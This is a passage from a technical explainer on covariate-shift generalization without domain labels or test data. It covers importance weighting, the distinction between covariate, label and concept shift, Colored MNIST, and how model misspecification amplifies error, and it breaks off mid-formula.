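# Covariate-Shift Generalization Without Domain Labels or Test Data

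## Predicting on unknown test data without domain labels

In statistics and machine learning, covariate-shift generalization is the problem of learning, from training data alone, a model that still predicts well when the mix of its inputs changes. The inputs, X, are called covariates, and the quantity to predict, Y, is called the outcome. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X differs between the training data and the data on which people later use the model, while the relation between X and Y stays the same. The problem is hardest when the training data combine several unlabelled subpopulations and the analyst has seen none of the later inputs.

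A standard example is predicting cancer survival at two hospitals where the disease and the drugs are the same. At one hospital, patients pay for their own treatment, so richer patients get better treatment and live longer, and income predicts survival well. At the other, public money pays for everyone's treatment, and income hardly predicts survival.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of patients survive with the better treatment and 40% without it, whatever their income. At the first hospital, 90% of rich patients and 10% of poor patients receive it, so 76% of the rich survive and 44% of the poor. At the second hospital, half of each group receives it, so 60% of each group survives. A forecast based on treatment is equally good at both hospitals. A forecast based on income that was learned at the first hospital is 16 percentage points too high for the rich and 16 too low for the poor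 at the second.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, define an environment as a joint distribution of X and Y. Each hospital is one environment, and a region or a period could also be one. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that training and test data are independent draws from a single such distribution (the IID assumption). Under this assumption, it makes sense to pick the model with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data, as empirical risk minimization (ERM) does. But ERM uses any correlation that lowers the training loss, without distinguishing between treatment and income. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, consider the IID assumption too strong for real use, especially when training data are collected with selection bias.

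### The formal problem

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, state the problem this way. The analyst has samples from a training distribution P_tr. The model will face an unknown test distribution P_te that satisfies

P_te(X, Y) = P_te(X) P_tr(Y | X)

and has the same support as P_tr, meaning that the same input values can occur under both. The task is to guarantee good performance on P_te.

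The equation fixes the second factor and lets the first vary. Income and treatment may be combined in any proportions at the new hospital, but a patient with a given income and treatment has the same chance of survival as at the first hospital. The support condition rules out test cases that the training distribution could never produce. If no poor patient at the first hospital could get the better treatment, its records would hold no direct evidence on how poor patients fare with it. For their theorems, Xu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every combination of covariate values has positive probability, which is demanding when there are many covariates.

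*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that meaningful prediction on the test data is not feasible without some assumption about how the distribution changes. Covariate shift is one such assumption. It excludes, for instance, concept shift, in which the relation between X and Y changes.

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best possible predictor under P_te is the conditional expectation E[Y | X], which under covariate shift is the same function as under P_tr. An analyst with unlimited data and a flexible enough model could therefore estimate it and ignore the shift. In practice, both data and models are limited. One source of error is misspecification, where the model class does not contain the true relation between X and Y. For example, a straight line cannot fit a curve everywhere, and ERM tends to leave the large errors where training inputs are rare, even though those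 inputs may be common in the test data.

### What the analyst knows

Studies of the problem differ in what information is available besides the training inputs and outcomes. A domain label identifies the environment a training sample came from.

| Setting | Training samples | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Inputs and outcomes | Inputs without outcomes |
| Domain generalization | Inputs, outcomes and domain labels | Nothing |
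| Covariate-shift generalization with latent heterogeneity | Inputs and outcomes, environments mixed and unmarked | Nothing |

Domain adaptation is the easiest of these settings. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) defines the unsupervised form as learning from labelled source data and only unlabelled inputs from the target. In the hospital example, the second hospital shares its patient register before anyone knows who survived. The register is enough to measure how the mix of patients differs between the hospitals, and importance weighting is the classical way to use that difference.

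### Importance weighting

The method goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Each training sample counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x),

the density of its input in the test data divided by the density in the training data. Take any fixed model f and loss ℓ. The weighted loss, averaged over the training distribution, is

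E_tr[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]
= ∫∫ [p_te(x) / p_tr(x)] ℓ(f(x), y) p_tr(x) p(y | x) dx dy
= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p_te(x) p(y | x) dx dy
= E_te[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The training density cancels, which requires it to be positive wherever the test density is. The last step holds only because p(y | x) is the same in both distributions. So the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, but the unweighted loss in general is not.

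For example, suppose 80% of training patients are young and 20% are old, the proportions are reversed in the test data, and a model errs on 10% of the young and 40% of the old. Its unweighted training error is 16% and its test error is 34%. Weighting the young by 0.25 and the old by 4 gives a training error of 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 40% = 34%, which matches the test error.

Weighting by the density ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the test loss, but it isn't always the best choice. Shimodaira showed that it is optimal in large samples when the model is misspecified. When the model is correctly specified, equal weights are optimal, and weighting by the ratio only adds noise. In moderate samples, the best weights fall between equal weights and the density ratio.

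In practice, the analyst has to estimate the ratio first and then train with the estimated weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how estimating the ratio directly became the dominant strategy, in place of estimating two densities and dividing one by the other. One direct method is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that a point x is a test input are an estimate of w(x).

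The ratio of test density to training density can be hard to estimate because it may have no upper limit. If training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and test inputs have density −log x, the ratio grows without bound near zero. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by dividing the test density by a mixture of the test and training densities. If the test distribution makes up a share α of the mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α. They estimate the relative ratio, cut off the largest values and convert the result back into the ordinary ratio.

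When all moments of the true ratio are finite, they prove that regression with these weights comes arbitrarily close to the best possible convergence rate, as it would with a known ratio. The number of unlabelled inputs has to grow as a power of the number of labelled samples. In the roughest case the theorem covers, that power is two, so ten times as many labelled samples require a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs. Collecting that many may be feasible for web text but is much less so for patient data.

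The problem is worse with many covariates, because the ratio has to account for changes in all of them, and each change in a covariate unrelated to the outcome makes the weights more variable. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, therefore compress the inputs into a few learned features and estimate the ratio from those. Of the four variants they tested, this method was the most accurate on all six datasets. On Moon, a synthetic dataset, its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for the same features without weights and 71.7% for weights without learned features.

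On Office-Caltech, a collection of images from four sources, the method did worse than most other adaptation methods on most transfers when every method started from a pretrained network. With the Amazon images as the target, it scored 85.9%, while plain ERM scored 95.8%. These results are a reason to doubt that weighting adds much when the features are already good, but they don't refute the theory, because Office-Caltech may not satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

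All of this work needs inputs from the test distribution. Without them, the numerator of w(x) is unknown, and the training data cannot determine it. For any positive function w that averages one over the training distribution, w(x) p_tr(x) is an input distribution with the same support as p_tr. It is therefore a permissible test distribution, and w is the correct weight for it. An analyst without test inputs needs some other reason for choosing the weights.

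### Training data with domain labels

Domain generalization relies on knowledge about the training data instead of knowledge of the test data. In the usual setup, a model trains on several related source domains and is tested on a target domain that was unavailable during training (*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, 2026). For example, a model trained on cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs should recognize a dog in a photograph. Domain labels can be as simple as the country or block of time each data point came from (Bühlmann, 2018, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*).

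The labels help because they let an analyst compare the two hospitals' files, see that income predicts survival in only one, and discard income as a predictor. But Kuang and colleagues object that such methods depend on the diversity of their training datasets and cannot deal with shifts that do not appear in them. If patients paid for treatment at both hospitals, income would predict survival in both files, and the comparison would give no reason to discard it. Kuang and colleagues add that, for most of these methods, the computation needed for training can grow exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

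### Latent heterogeneity

Now merge the two hospitals' files and lose the column with the hospital's name. The training data then have latent heterogeneity: they mix several environments, and no domain label shows which sample belongs to which. If environment e contributes a share π_e of the samples, the pooled distribution is

P_tr(X, Y) = [Σ_e π_e P_e(X)] P(Y | X).

Pooling the data removes the information about which inputs came from which environment, but it preserves the relation between inputs and outcome, since all the environments share it. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of rich patients and equal numbers of poor patients, survival in the merged data is 68% among the rich and 52% among the poor. A model that uses income alone would predict those figures, which are wrong for both hospitals.

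Missing domain labels are common in practice. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* that modern datasets often merge several sources without recording which data came from which source. Sometimes the record exists but is not public. *Learning Instrumental Variable from Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2022) considers data in which interviewers differ in how they assign treatments, and finds that public datasets rarely include information about the interviewers because of privacy rules and missing data. Cancer researchers merge data anyway because a single laboratory seldom has enough samples. *Data Science vs. Statistics* (2018) cites The Cancer Genome Atlas, a consortium of many laboratories, where combining the data still introduces biases despite great care over common protocols.

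Even a complete set of environment labels can be too coarse to use. Liu, Hu and colleagues construct a small example with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background (grass or water) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In the first of two labelled training environments, 90% of the cats are in water with Irma's signature and 10% are on grass with Eric's. In the second, 90% are in water with Eric's signature and 10% are on grass with Irma's. The dogs have the opposite background and signature in each case.

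Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is unreliable, because Irma's name goes with cats in one and with dogs in the other. The background still looks reliable, because water goes with cats 90% of the time in both. But each environment contains a minority group in which that association is reversed. Splitting each environment into its two groups would reveal this, but the recorded labels are too coarse to do so.

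### Average error and stability error

A single test score cannot show whether a model holds up across environments, so Kuang and colleagues use two numbers. For m test environments, with Error(e) the model's error in environment e,

Average error = (1/m) Σ_e Error(e)

Stability error = √[ (1/(m − 1)) Σ_e (Error(e) − Average error)² ].

The first is the mean over environments, weighting each equally regardless of size, and the second is the standard deviation. Their stable prediction problem is to train a model on data from one environment so that both stay small.

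Suppose one model has errors of 10%, 10%, 10% and 50% at four hospitals, and another has 20%, 22%, 18% and 24%. Their average errors are almost the same, at 20% and 21%, but their stability errors are 20 and about 2.6 percentage points. Most people would prefer the second model if they did not know which hospital they were going to.

Stability error means little without the average error, since a model that is wrong half the time in every environment has a stability error of zero. It also differs from a worst-case criterion, such as the one Liu, Hu and colleagues adopt, which uses only the error in the environment where it is highest. Average error and stability error both depend on which environments the researcher includes. For example, if four test hospitals closely resemble the training hospital, almost any model will have a low stability error.

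## How covariate shift differs from other distribution shifts

Covariate shift is one of several ways in which two environments can differ. A correction that works for one kind of shift can give wrong answers under another, so it matters which kind the analyst faces. The usual classification starts from the fact that any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

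Both factorizations of P(X, Y) are always valid, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that they suit different problems. The one with P(Y | X) is convenient for predicting effects from causes, such as illness from age, and the one with P(X | Y) for inferring causes from effects, such as influenza from a cough. More people have influenza in winter, but it causes a cough about as often as it does in summer.

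The main kinds of shift differ in what stays fixed:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Many authors call this prior probability shift.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) changes. In the strict sense, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses, P(X) also stays the same.

### Three ways for illness to rise from 16% to 34%

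Suppose a disease affects 10% of young people and 40% of old people, and 80% of the training sample is young. Then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of the sample is ill. In the test population only 20% are young, so 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% are ill. The risk at each age is the same in both groups, so this is a covariate shift.

The example also shows that P(Y) can change without label shift. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same point, noting that the prevalence of a disease depends on P(X), so it changes when the make-up of the population changes.

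Label shift can produce the same 34% illness rate while the age distributions among the ill and among the well stay fixed. Of every 100 people in the training sample, 16 are ill, including 8 who are old, and 84 are well, including 12 who are old. So half of the ill are old, and one in seven of the well. If 34 of every 100 people are now ill, 17 of them are old and 17 are young, while the 66 well people include about 9.4 old and 56.6 young. The risk of illness is then 17/26.4, or about 0.64, for the old and 17/73.6, or about 0.23, for the young.

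An epidemic is unlikely to work this way, since illness does not cause age. But a study that recruits extra patients from a hospital ward would change its own data in this way.

In an example of concept shift, the population stays 80% young, but a more infectious strain raises the risk of illness to 25% for the young and 70% for the old. The overall illness rate is again 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 70% = 34%.

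| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ill | 16% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Share old | 20% | 80% | 26% | 20% |
| P(ill \| young) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| P(ill \| old) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| P(old \| ill) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| P(old \| well) | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

A model that learned the risks from the training sample predicts 10% for the young and 40% for the old, and those predictions are still right only under covariate shift.

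### The kind of shift depends on what the analyst records

Whether a change counts as a covariate shift depends partly on the choice of covariates. Suppose that half of the old people in the training sample smoke, and that the risk of illness among the old is 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for nonsmokers, which averages to 0.4. If the share of smokers among the old then rises to 90%, the average risk for an old person becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

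If the dataset records smoking, an increase in the number of old smokers is a covariate shift, because each old smoker's risk of illness is unchanged. If the dataset records only age, the same change is a concept shift, because P(ill | old) has risen from 0.4 to 0.56.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes in P(Y | X) are common in tabular data and describes a real case. A classifier trained on census data from 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between covariates and income was different there. This difference was large for educated people in fields such as management, finance and law, where communication matters, and the dataset did not record how well people spoke English. Adding that covariate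 reduced the drop to 2.1 points. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a covariate that repairs one shift may not help with another.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. He proves a precise condition for when an analyst can safely reduce the covariates X to a smaller summary T, either by dropping some of them or by combining them. Covariate shift in X guarantees covariate shift in T, for every test distribution that stays within the training support, if and only if

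P(Y | T) = P(Y | X)

in the training data. In other words, T has to retain everything in X that bears on the outcome. The smoking example shows why nothing weaker will do. If smoking affects the risk at a given age, consider a test population made up only of smokers. It is a legitimate covariate shift of the full data, but the risk for an old person is now 0.6, so the relation between age and illness has changed.

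The theorem also applies to learned features. Some methods compress the inputs before estimating importance weights, and covariate shift in the raw inputs doesn't guarantee covariate shift in the compressed ones. Label shift is preserved under compression, because if the distribution of X given Y is fixed, so is the distribution of any function of X given Y.

Recording more covariates makes the covariate-shift assumption more plausible, but it also makes the support condition harder to meet.

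### Why one covariate can mislead when P(Y | X) is fixed

The same averaging explains how income could predict survival at one hospital and not at another, even though survival given treatment and income was the same at both. Split the covariates into stable variables S, which suffice to predict the outcome, and unstable variables V, which are all the others. Kuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*, assume that P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), and that this function is the same in every environment. Then

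P(S, V, Y) = P(Y | S) P(S, V),

and any difference between environments must come from the joint distribution of S and V. But the relation between the outcome and V alone is

P(Y | V = v) = Σ_s P(Y | S = s) P(S = s | V = v).

The last factor is part of P(X), which can vary under covariate shift. If S is treatment and V is income, this factor is the share of each income group that gets the better treatment, and it differs between the two hospitals.

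Xu and colleagues likewise place no restriction on how S and V are related. In their standard model, the outcome is f(S) plus noise that is independent of all the covariates. V can be closely related to S in one environment and unrelated to it in the next. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute spurious correlations between V and the outcome to this variation in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*. Kuang and colleagues give the example of grass, which predicts dogs well if most dogs in the training photographs stand on it.

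An analyst who has V but not S has the same problem as the analyst who recorded age but not smoking. The move between hospitals is a concept shift for a model that uses only income.

### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

Many shifts arise from the way people or objects enter the training data. Let s = 1 mark a sample that the dataset includes. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x).

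If the chance of inclusion depends only on x, the fraction equals one and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, so selection on X produces a covariate shift. According to *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), this typically occurs when samples with certain features are costly or difficult to obtain. A clinic that struggles to recruit old people will have too few of them, but the ones it recruits will have the usual risk for their age. If it recruits none, the support condition fails.

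If inclusion depends only on y, the same calculation with x and y exchanged shows that P(x | y) stays the same, which makes it a label shift. The usual medical example is a case-control study, which recruits patients and healthy people in chosen proportions. Suppose such a study takes equal numbers of ill and well people from the original population in the age example. About 78% of its old participants and 37% of its young ones will be ill, compared with 40% and 10% in the population, so the study's percentages greatly overstate each group's risk of illness.

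Selection can also depend on a variable that the dataset leaves out. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, simulate a model that predicts tumour volume from a CT scan. The image signal is the sum of tumour volume, contrast-agent dose and noise. If researchers discard scans because of the image itself, for example because it is too noisy, the result is covariate shift. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, P(Y | X) changes, because a strong signal can come from a large tumour or a high dose, and high doses are now more common. A model trained on this dataset will underestimate tumour volume in patients who received lower doses.

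So knowing that a dataset has selection bias isn't enough to choose a correction. The analyst also has to know what the selection depended on and whether the data include it.

### Colored MNIST is not a covariate shift

The distinction matters for reading experiments, because a common test of robustness to distribution shift falls outside the definition of covariate shift. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a coloured version in which a model has to predict a binary label, and colour is a good clue in training and a bad one in the test. The construction has three steps:

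1. Each image gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The final label Y is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 25%.
3. The colour is a copy of the final label, flipped with probability p. In the two training environments p is 20% and 10%. In the test environment it is 90%.

Colour follows the noisy final label and not the digit. It therefore carries information about whether the label was flipped, which no model could get from the shape. Take an image of a digit from 5 to 9 whose colour also points to label 1. Its label is 1 with probability 75%, in which case the colour agrees with probability 1 − p. Its label is 0 with probability 25%, in which case the colour points to 1 with probability p. So

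P(Y = 1 | digit 1, colour 1) = 0.75(1 − p) / [0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p],

where "digit 1" means a preliminary label of 1. This gives 0.92 and 0.96 in the training environments and 0.25 in the test environment. Even with a training flip rate of 25%, which would make colour exactly as reliable as shape, it would fall from 0.90 to 0.25. The inputs are the same and the probability of the outcome is very different, so this is not a covariate shift.

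It isn't a label shift either, because P(Y) is the same in all three environments, while the colours that go with each label change. The taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which Tasche sets out, treats a change in P(X | Y) with P(Y) fixed as a form of concept shift.

If colour had followed the preliminary label instead, changing p would be a pure covariate shift. Colour would add no information about the outcome beyond what the shape already provides, so the probability above would be 0.75 in every environment.

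ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A model that only copied the colour would score 85% and 10%. Copying the colour is the best possible rule in the pooled training data, even when colour and shape disagree. The failure therefore isn't caused by too little data or too simple a model, since even a perfect estimate of the training P(Y | X) would fail just as badly. Such an estimate would solve the problem under covariate shift, because P(Y | X) would be the same in training and test.

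The relation between digit and label is still stable, with P(Y | digit) at 0.75 in every environment, and a model trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test environment. Later work has kept using the test, including *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a method for invariant learning, the search for relations that hold in all the training environments. A good score is evidence that a method can ignore a misleading clue, but it is weak evidence about covariate-shift generalization, which assumes that the best predictor given all the inputs never changes.

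### What an analyst can detect or correct without test labels

An analyst who has test inputs but no test outcomes can in principle detect covariate shift, because it is a change in the inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes detecting it as possible but difficult.

The estimated illness rate is then easy to correct. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) describes the standard estimator, which averages the predicted probabilities over the test inputs. With 20% young and 80% old people, it gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, which is correct. Counting yes-or-no predictions does not work, because neither age group has a risk above 50%, so a classifier that picks the more likely outcome for each person would classify nobody as ill.

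*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* shows that, under label shift, a change in the inputs implies a change in P(Y). The analyst can often work out how large the change in P(Y) is. If a share q of the test population is ill, the share of old people must be q/2 + (1 − q)/7, so if 26.4% of the population is old, q is 34%. The model needs no retraining. As Dockès and colleagues note, Bayes' rule is enough to adjust its predictions. Here it multiplies the odds of illness by (0.34/0.16) / (0.66/0.84), or about 2.7, which turns 0.40 into 0.64 and 0.10 into 0.23.

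Under strict concept shift, the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that no statistical test can then detect the change from unlabelled inputs. Every unlabelled sample is equally probable with and without the shift, so any test raises the alarm with the same probability in both cases. Its false-alarm and missed-detection rates therefore add up to one, which is no better than random guessing. An announcement that the labelling rules have changed, or a few newly labelled examples, can help.

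To use these corrections, the analyst must already know which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose she knows only that the share of old people has risen from 20% to 26.4%. About 18% of the test population is ill if this is a covariate shift, and 34% if it is a label shift. A model that predicts that everyone is well therefore has an error rate of either 18% or 34%, and she can't tell which from the inputs, since they are the same in both cases. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) likewise notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously.

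Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, its test accuracy is identifiable only if the training distribution and the test inputs together determine the test P(Y | X). So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. Their own method estimates accuracy as the fraction of test inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on held-out samples from the training distribution. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it too must fail under some shifts.

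Tasche considers it impossible to distinguish covariate shift from label shift from such data alone, which is slightly too strong for the age example. Under label shift, the share of old people must lie between one in seven, if everyone is well, and one in two, if everyone is ill, so a test population that is 80% old rules label shift out. Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of ages, so the test inputs can never rule it out, nor can they confirm it.

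Assuming factorizable joint shift avoids the choice between covariate shift and label shift because it includes both, but it is too permissive to be of much use without test outcomes. Under covariate shift, the ratio of the test density to the training density at (x, y) depends only on x, and under label shift it depends only on y. Factorizable joint shift allows the ratio to be any product u(x)v(y). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, which makes it a fairly natural assumption. In the age example, however, it would make 26.4% old people compatible with any illness rate strictly between 0% and 100%, because one can always rescale the rows and columns of a two-by-two table to give the desired totals.

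In covariate-shift generalization, the analyst lacks even the test inputs, so she cannot make any of these corrections before the model is in use. Without domain labels, she also cannot check whether P(Y | X) was the same across the environments in her training data. She has to justify assuming covariate shift from how the data were collected and whether the covariates include what drives the outcome.

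## Why a model fails when the input-output relation stays the same

A model that had learned P(Y | X) exactly would not fail under covariate shift, so a model that fails must have learned a different relation. Either its function class does not contain the true relation, or training did not find it.

### When the model class contains the true relation

A model class is well specified if some parameter value θ* gives the true P(Y | X). Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameter θ assigns to outcome y, and let the loss be −log p_θ(y | x), which makes ERM the same as maximum likelihood estimation. At any single input x, the expected loss of θ exceeds that of θ* by

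E[log p_θ*(Y | x) − log p_θ(Y | x)] = KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ≥ 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, uses this inequality to show that θ* minimizes the expected loss under the training and test distributions alike. Since θ* is at least as good as any rival at every x, it is at least as good on average over any mix of x. That includes a mix of several hospitals without labels, so latent heterogeneity does no harm here.

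In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) call a parameter a pointwise dominator if it is best at every input. If one exists, no shift in the test distribution harms its performance, but they say that such a parameter almost never exists for real data.

The argument so far assumes unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study what happens with n training samples. Under regularity conditions, and once n is large enough, they bound the excess test loss of maximum likelihood by a multiple of

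Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the parameter estimates are, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the test data.

For example, take linear regression with d independent standard normal covariates in training. If their means shift by a vector α and their variances change to σ² in the test data, the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten covariates, the trace is 10 when nothing shifts and 110 when the mean of one covariate moves by ten standard deviations. The analyst then needs eleven times as many samples for the same accuracy, but the error still goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

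Ge and colleagues also prove that no estimator can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even one designed for the particular test distribution. Shimodaira's earlier result in favour of equal weights covered only weighted likelihood estimators in large samples.

### When the class leaves the true relation out

Under misspecification there is generally no parameter that is best everywhere, and ERM puts the errors where they cost least on the training data.

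Wen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting straight lines to curves. In one case, the true relation is a cubic curve on the interval from −1.5 to 2.5. No line fits the whole interval well, but one does fit well between −0.5 and 0.5. If the training inputs cover the whole interval and the test inputs lie in the middle, ERM fits a line that is far from the best line for the test data. More training data of the same kind will not fix this. Ge and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameter in misspecified cases where maximum likelihood weighted by the density ratio converges to the right one.

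In a second case, the curve stays within a small ε of the best line. Wen and colleagues conclude that this line's loss is within ε of the optimum for any test inputs in the interval, so reweighting can reduce the loss only slightly.

Even when the class contains a good predictor, ERM may not choose it. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) assume that some predictor in the class is within ε of the truth at every input, and that the ratio of test density to training density never exceeds C. That predictor's squared test error is then at most ε². They prove that ERM's squared test error can come arbitrarily close to Cε², even with infinite data, and call this misspecification amplification.

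Their construction uses only two predictors. Suppose a small region contains 1% of the training inputs and nearly all the test inputs. The first predictor is off by 0.05 everywhere, for a squared error of 0.0025. The second is exact outside the region and off by 0.49 inside it, so its squared training error is 0.01 × 0.49², or about 0.0024. ERM picks the second predictor because its training error is lower, but that predictor's squared error on the test data is about 0.24, nearly a hundred times that of the first.

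Amplification can be avoided in this setting. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares each pair of predictors only on the inputs where they differ by at least a threshold, and chooses the predictor that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, a threshold of 0.15 restricts the comparison to the small region, where the first predictor wins. They prove that the method's test error is eventually of order ε², whatever the density ratio.

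The guarantee depends on the class containing a predictor that is close to the truth everywhere. If the best predictor is close only on average over the training inputs, they show that no method confined to the class can avoid amplification. For an analyst who can choose which inputs to label, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) gives an error bound under which a suitable choice of training inputs can counteract the misspecification instead of amplifying it.

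### How correlated covariates enlarge a small error

For linear models, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, trace the problem to collinearity, which means that some covariates are nearly linear functions of others. They suppose that

Y = β₀ + βᵀX + b(X) + noise, with |b(X)| ≤ δ.

The function b is the part that the linear model leaves out, and it is never larger than δ. Let β̂ be the slopes that least squares would find with infinite data, and let Δ = β̂ − β be their error. Write X̃ and b̃ for X and b(X) minus their means, and Σ for the covariance matrix of X. The bound on Δ follows in four steps:

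1. Least squares chooses Δ so that ΔᵀX̃ is as close as possible to b̃ on average, which gives Δ = Σ⁻¹E[b̃X̃].
2. As the best linear approximation to b̃, ΔᵀX̃ cannot have a larger variance than b̃ has. Hence ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ δ².
3. Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of X in the direction in which it varies least. Then ΔᵀΣΔ ≥ γ²‖Δ‖².
4. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ/γ.

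If the inputs have length at most one, the intercept can be off by another δ + δ/γ, so Shen and colleagues state the total as 2δ/γ + δ. This total does not depend on sample size because the analysis assumes infinite data.

For two standardized covariates with correlation ρ, γ² is 1 − |ρ|. The slope bound is δ when they are uncorrelated, 3.2δ when the correlation is 0.9 and 10δ when it is 0.99. The bound grows because, when two covariates almost always rise and fall together, raising one coefficient and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions. Fitting the model can then change the coefficients a lot for a slight improvement in fit.

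By step 2, this change adds at most δ² to the squared error on the training distribution. That error can grow when the correlation between the covariates falls. If the correlation drops from 0.9 to −0.9, the variance of X in the critical direction rises from 0.1 to 1.9, and a squared error of δ² can become 19δ². This resembles the amplification that Amortila and colleagues describe, but with a ratio of variances instead of a ratio of densities.

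Shen and colleagues also ran simulations with ten covariates in correlated pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, the absolute errors of the least-squares coefficients totaled 3.24 with 500 samples and still totaled 3.17 with 10,000. However, the term b in these simulations is a linear function of the covariates, so least squares describes the training data correctly. Its coefficients are wrong only if b changes between environments. Shen and colleagues allow b to change, but that would alter P(Y | X), so it would not be a pure covariate shift.

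### An unstable variable in place of a missing curve

A small example shows the same kind of failure with P(Y | X) strictly fixed. Let S be a standard normal variable and let q = S² − 1, which has mean zero and variance 2 and is uncorrelated with S. The outcome and a second covariate are

Y = S + 0.5q + noise,
V = q + n,

where n is independent normal noise with variance 0.5. The best prediction from both covariates is S + 0.5(S² − 1), so V adds nothing for anyone who knows S and uses the right curve.

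The analyst, however, fits a linear model in S and V, with no squared term. The covariance of V with Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the variance of V is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Since V is uncorrelated with S, least squares gives S the coefficient 1 and V the coefficient 1/2.5 = 0.4. Apart from the noise in Y, the prediction is off by

0.5q − 0.4V = 0.1q − 0.4n,

whose mean square is 0.01 × 2 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.10. A linear model that uses S alone is off by 0.5q, with a mean square of 0.50. So V removes four fifths of the error by standing in for the missing curve.

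In another environment, where V = −q + n, S has the same distribution as before and Y depends on S in the same way. Only the relation between S and V has changed, which is a covariate shift. The prediction is off by 0.9q − 0.4n, with a mean square of 0.81 × 2 + 0.08 = 1.70. The model that uses S alone still has an error of 0.50.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, give the general form. Suppose the true relation is Y = β_S S + g(S) + noise and the analyst leaves out g. With one variable of each kind, both with mean zero, least squares gives V the coefficient

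E[V g(S)] / E[V²] + (E[VS] / E[V²]) (β_S − β̂_S).

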